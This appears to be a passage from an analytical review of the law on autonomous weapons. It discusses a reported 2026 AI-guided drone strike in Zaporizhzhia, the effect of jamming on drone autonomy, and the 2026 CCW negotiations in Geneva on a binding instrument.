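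Yildirim (2026), in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, summarises a New York Times investigation of a later strike that killed civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A Russian drone fully controlled by AI was heading for propane tanks at a petrol station when it hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy. Experts told the newspaper that the system was experimental. It ran on an Nvidia minicomputer. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that this minicomputer is not for sale in Russia but is available through resale markets. Those markets would also make it harder for a treaty to control the components.

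The existing rules apply to this strike fairly easily. Whoever launched the drone had to judge whether the tanks were a military objective and how many people an explosion there might kill. This supports Pomès's view that the law covers such weapons, but it does not support him on prevention, because three people died while the rules were in force. A new treaty would not have saved them either unless Russia had joined and obeyed it.

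Of the volume's claims, the belief that there was no urgency has held up worst. One reason, according to a July 2026 report by the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, is that jamming along parts of the Ukrainian front blocks almost all radio links and satellite navigation, so drones there need some ability to act by themselves. This also qualifies Danet's premise that policy, not technology, determines how violent a conflict becomes. Politicians chose the war, but an army that wants its drones to work under jamming has a strong technical reason to make them autonomous.

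Danet's point about definition stands. A pilot may choose a target and let the drone finish the attack when the signal fails, while another drone of the same model searches for a target by itself. The first is arguably a guided weapon and the second an autonomous one, but an inspector opening them might find identical parts.

### The Geneva talks and the 2026 deadline

The governmental experts who discuss autonomous weapons under the CCW agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019, the first of which is that IHL applies in full to such weapons. In 2023 the treaty's members asked the group to formulate elements of an instrument by 2026, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group's chair collected these elements in a "rolling text". A committee of the French National Assembly described the version of 12 May 2025 as a basis for consensus and urged the government to promote negotiations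 on it. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026.

France was among 50 states that asked on 22 October 2026 for a strict mandate to negotiate. According to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, the group planned for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a timetable for binding rules. The United States largely preferred to let each state impose its own controls in line with IHL. The US position is close to Pomès's thesis, whereas the French government had moved towards new law.

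The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Halfway through, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted the supporters of a binding instrument in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block an agreement.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the drafting for Lex International, a group that favours a treaty. A clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark text that delegates have not agreed on. A heavily qualified new sentence suggested that the instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". The diplomats were arguing over much the same question that divides Pomès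 from advocates of a treaty.

The majority made further concessions on Friday night, when the protocol became "an instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were removed by half past three. The final text commits states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but leaves its legal status open. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives 2028 as the new target date. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement, while campaigners called it a watered-down mandate.

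The outcome is poor evidence that existing law is adequate. Two powerful states did not want binding limits, but a state may refuse limits because it wants the weapons, whatever its lawyers think of IHL. The outcome does support Danet's demand that anyone proposing new rules first ask whether they will affect the behaviour of those bound by them.

Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from these weapons must now work outside the CCW. Governments negotiated treaties outside it on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but neither Russia nor the United States joined either one. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could set a standard and pressure manufacturers in the countries that joined, but Russian drones like the one that exploded in Zaporizhzhia would still be subject only to existing law.
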